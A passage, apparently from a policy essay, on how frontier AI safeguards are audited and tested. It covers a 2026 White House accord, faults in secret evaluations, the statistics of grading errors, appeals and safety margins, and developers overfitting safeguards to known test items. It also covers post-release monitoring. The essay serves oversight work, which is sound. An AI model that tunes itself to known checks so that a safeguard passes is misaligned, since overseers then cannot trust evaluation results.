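| White House accord | Roadmap and internal standards | An external auditor, voluntarily | None among the announced commitments |

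Six companies signed the White House accord in September 2026: Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX. Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, describes it as a continuation of self-regulation. In December the companies agreed to form internal safety teams, hire external auditors and announce a roadmap for technical controls by December 31, according to Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*. By January 31, 2027, they are to have minimum internal standards for those controls, and they aim to hold a review by an independent board committee. The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

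Hiring an auditor by a fixed date is an easy target to meet. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, asks who will audit the auditors. She runs a company that sells accredited AI assessments, so she would benefit from stricter rules, but her question is a good one. *Frontier AI Auditing* proposes a nonprofit body modelled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which oversees the auditors of US public companies. The new body could withdraw an auditor's accreditation for poor work.

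### The case against secret tests

Secret tests can have faults that few people can notice. AISI disclosed that its Zero Energy range had a misconfigured router, and CAISI disclosed that its private version of CVE-Bench counted a crashed server as a successful attack.

Small grading errors can decide whether a safeguard passes a test. Suppose a test has 200 harmful requests, allows five failures, and uses a grader that wrongly marks 3% of refusals as harmful answers. A safeguard that refused every request would get six failures on average, and would be more likely to fail than to pass.

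One remedy is to let the company comment before publication without letting it control the conclusions. METR did this in its earlier review of Anthropic's risk report, where the company's feedback led to clearer wording and a better method. An evaluator can also publish each batch of items after its last use, so other researchers can look for mistakes. This comes too late for the company whose release the test delayed, and it is unsuitable for questions that would help someone build a weapon. The evaluator could instead show those questions to a second group of experts with security clearance.

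Secrecy also makes results hard to reproduce. When Anthropic announced METR's access, Hugging Face's policy chief, Irene Solaiman, said that evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests also matter, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Cotra argues more broadly that people can't develop safety standards if they have to rely on opaque judgments. Other researchers need to see the evidence to debate what it means. Deep access doesn't solve this if the company redacts most of what the evaluator found informative.

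Developers also complain that they can't tell what to fix from a bare "fail". Sample items help by showing the format and difficulty, but they also give developers something to imitate. After a failure, the evaluator can explain the general weakness, give a few new examples, and retest with different items.

The last objection is that an evaluator that can block a release with an unexplained verdict could favour one company, or demand changes that have little to do with safety. Allowing appeals to a second evaluator would provide a check on this power but, depending on the rules, could also make a weak safeguard more likely to pass. In the earlier example, a safeguard that failed on 4% of requests had about a 19% chance of passing the 200-request test. If a company can appeal any failure to a second evaluator, which uses 200 fresh requests, and needs to pass only one of the two tests, that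 chance rises to about 34%.

Combining the two tests means a company no longer benefits from simply trying again. With a limit of 10 failures across all 400 requests, the same safeguard would pass about 7% of the time. The second evaluator can still overturn the first result if it finds a fault in the test.

### Making a single pass count for less

Even a well-run secret test gives one result on one set of items. A regulator can rely less on that result by adding a safety margin. The EU code requires developers to include one when they decide whether a risk is acceptable, and to take account of uncertainties such as weak elicitation. Anthropic's early warning threshold for automated research also leaves a margin, because it is meant to give warning before the danger from that capability becomes serious. METR could therefore think it plausible that models had crossed the threshold while still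 judging the risk to be low.

Suppose a safeguard's highest acceptable failure rate is 2.5%. Allowing five failures in a test of 200 requests leaves no margin for chance. To be 95% confident that the true rate is below 2.5%, an evaluator could allow only one failure. A safeguard that fails on 4% of requests would then pass about 0.3% of the time, but a good one that fails on 1% would pass only about 40% of the time. A larger test would reject fewer good safeguards at the same level of confidence. With 1,000 requests, the evaluator could allow 16 failures, and the good safeguard would pass about 97% of the time.

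That margin covers chance but not overfitting. To adjust for overfitting, an evaluator could compare how often a developer's earlier safeguards failed on known and fresh items. If they usually failed 3 percentage points more often on the fresh ones, the evaluator could add 3 points to the next safeguard's failure rate on the known test. The adjustment would be rough, since the next safeguard might be overfitted more or less than the earlier ones.

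Another approach is to require several kinds of evidence that developers would find hard to overfit in the same way. In the example of 1,000 models, 760 safe models and 160 dangerous ones passed the test after developers had tuned to it. Suppose those models take a second test that passes 95% of safe models and 20% of dangerous ones. If a model's results on the two tests are unrelated, 722 safe models and 32 dangerous ones pass both, and the dangerous share falls from about 17% to 4%. But if the second test misses the same dangerous behavior as the first, all 160 dangerous models could pass again, and their share would be about 18%.

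A second set of prompts in the same style may therefore add very little. A red team that invents its own attacks, a search of the training data and a study of how the model behaves inside the company are more likely to fail for different reasons. Apollo's original plan for OpenAI had this advantage because it covered training, evaluations and internal use. An assessment limited to one part of one model's training would lose much of that advantage.

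Monitoring after release can find failures that no test of practical size would catch. If a safeguard fails once in 10,000 harmful requests, a test with 1,000 requests has about a 90% chance of missing the problem. In real use, the same safeguard might face a million such requests and fail about 100 times. But the developer has to recognise those failures. If it looks for them with the same filter that let them through, it will probably miss them again. People or a different system therefore need to check a sample of ordinary conversations.

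The pressure to pass is greatest at launch, so evaluators can also run some assessments at other times. METR designed its assessment of four companies' internal AI agents to be repeatable without waiting for new models. *Frontier AI Auditing* recommends that every audit finding state its assumptions and expire automatically when one of them stops being true. A developer that changed a filter after release, for example, could no longer cite the old pass and would need a new assessment.

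Monitoring protects people only if the developer can act on the results. A company that serves a model from its own computers can tighten the filters, restrict an ability or withdraw the model. The developer of an open-weight model can't do this once the weights are public, so the tests before release need wider margins.
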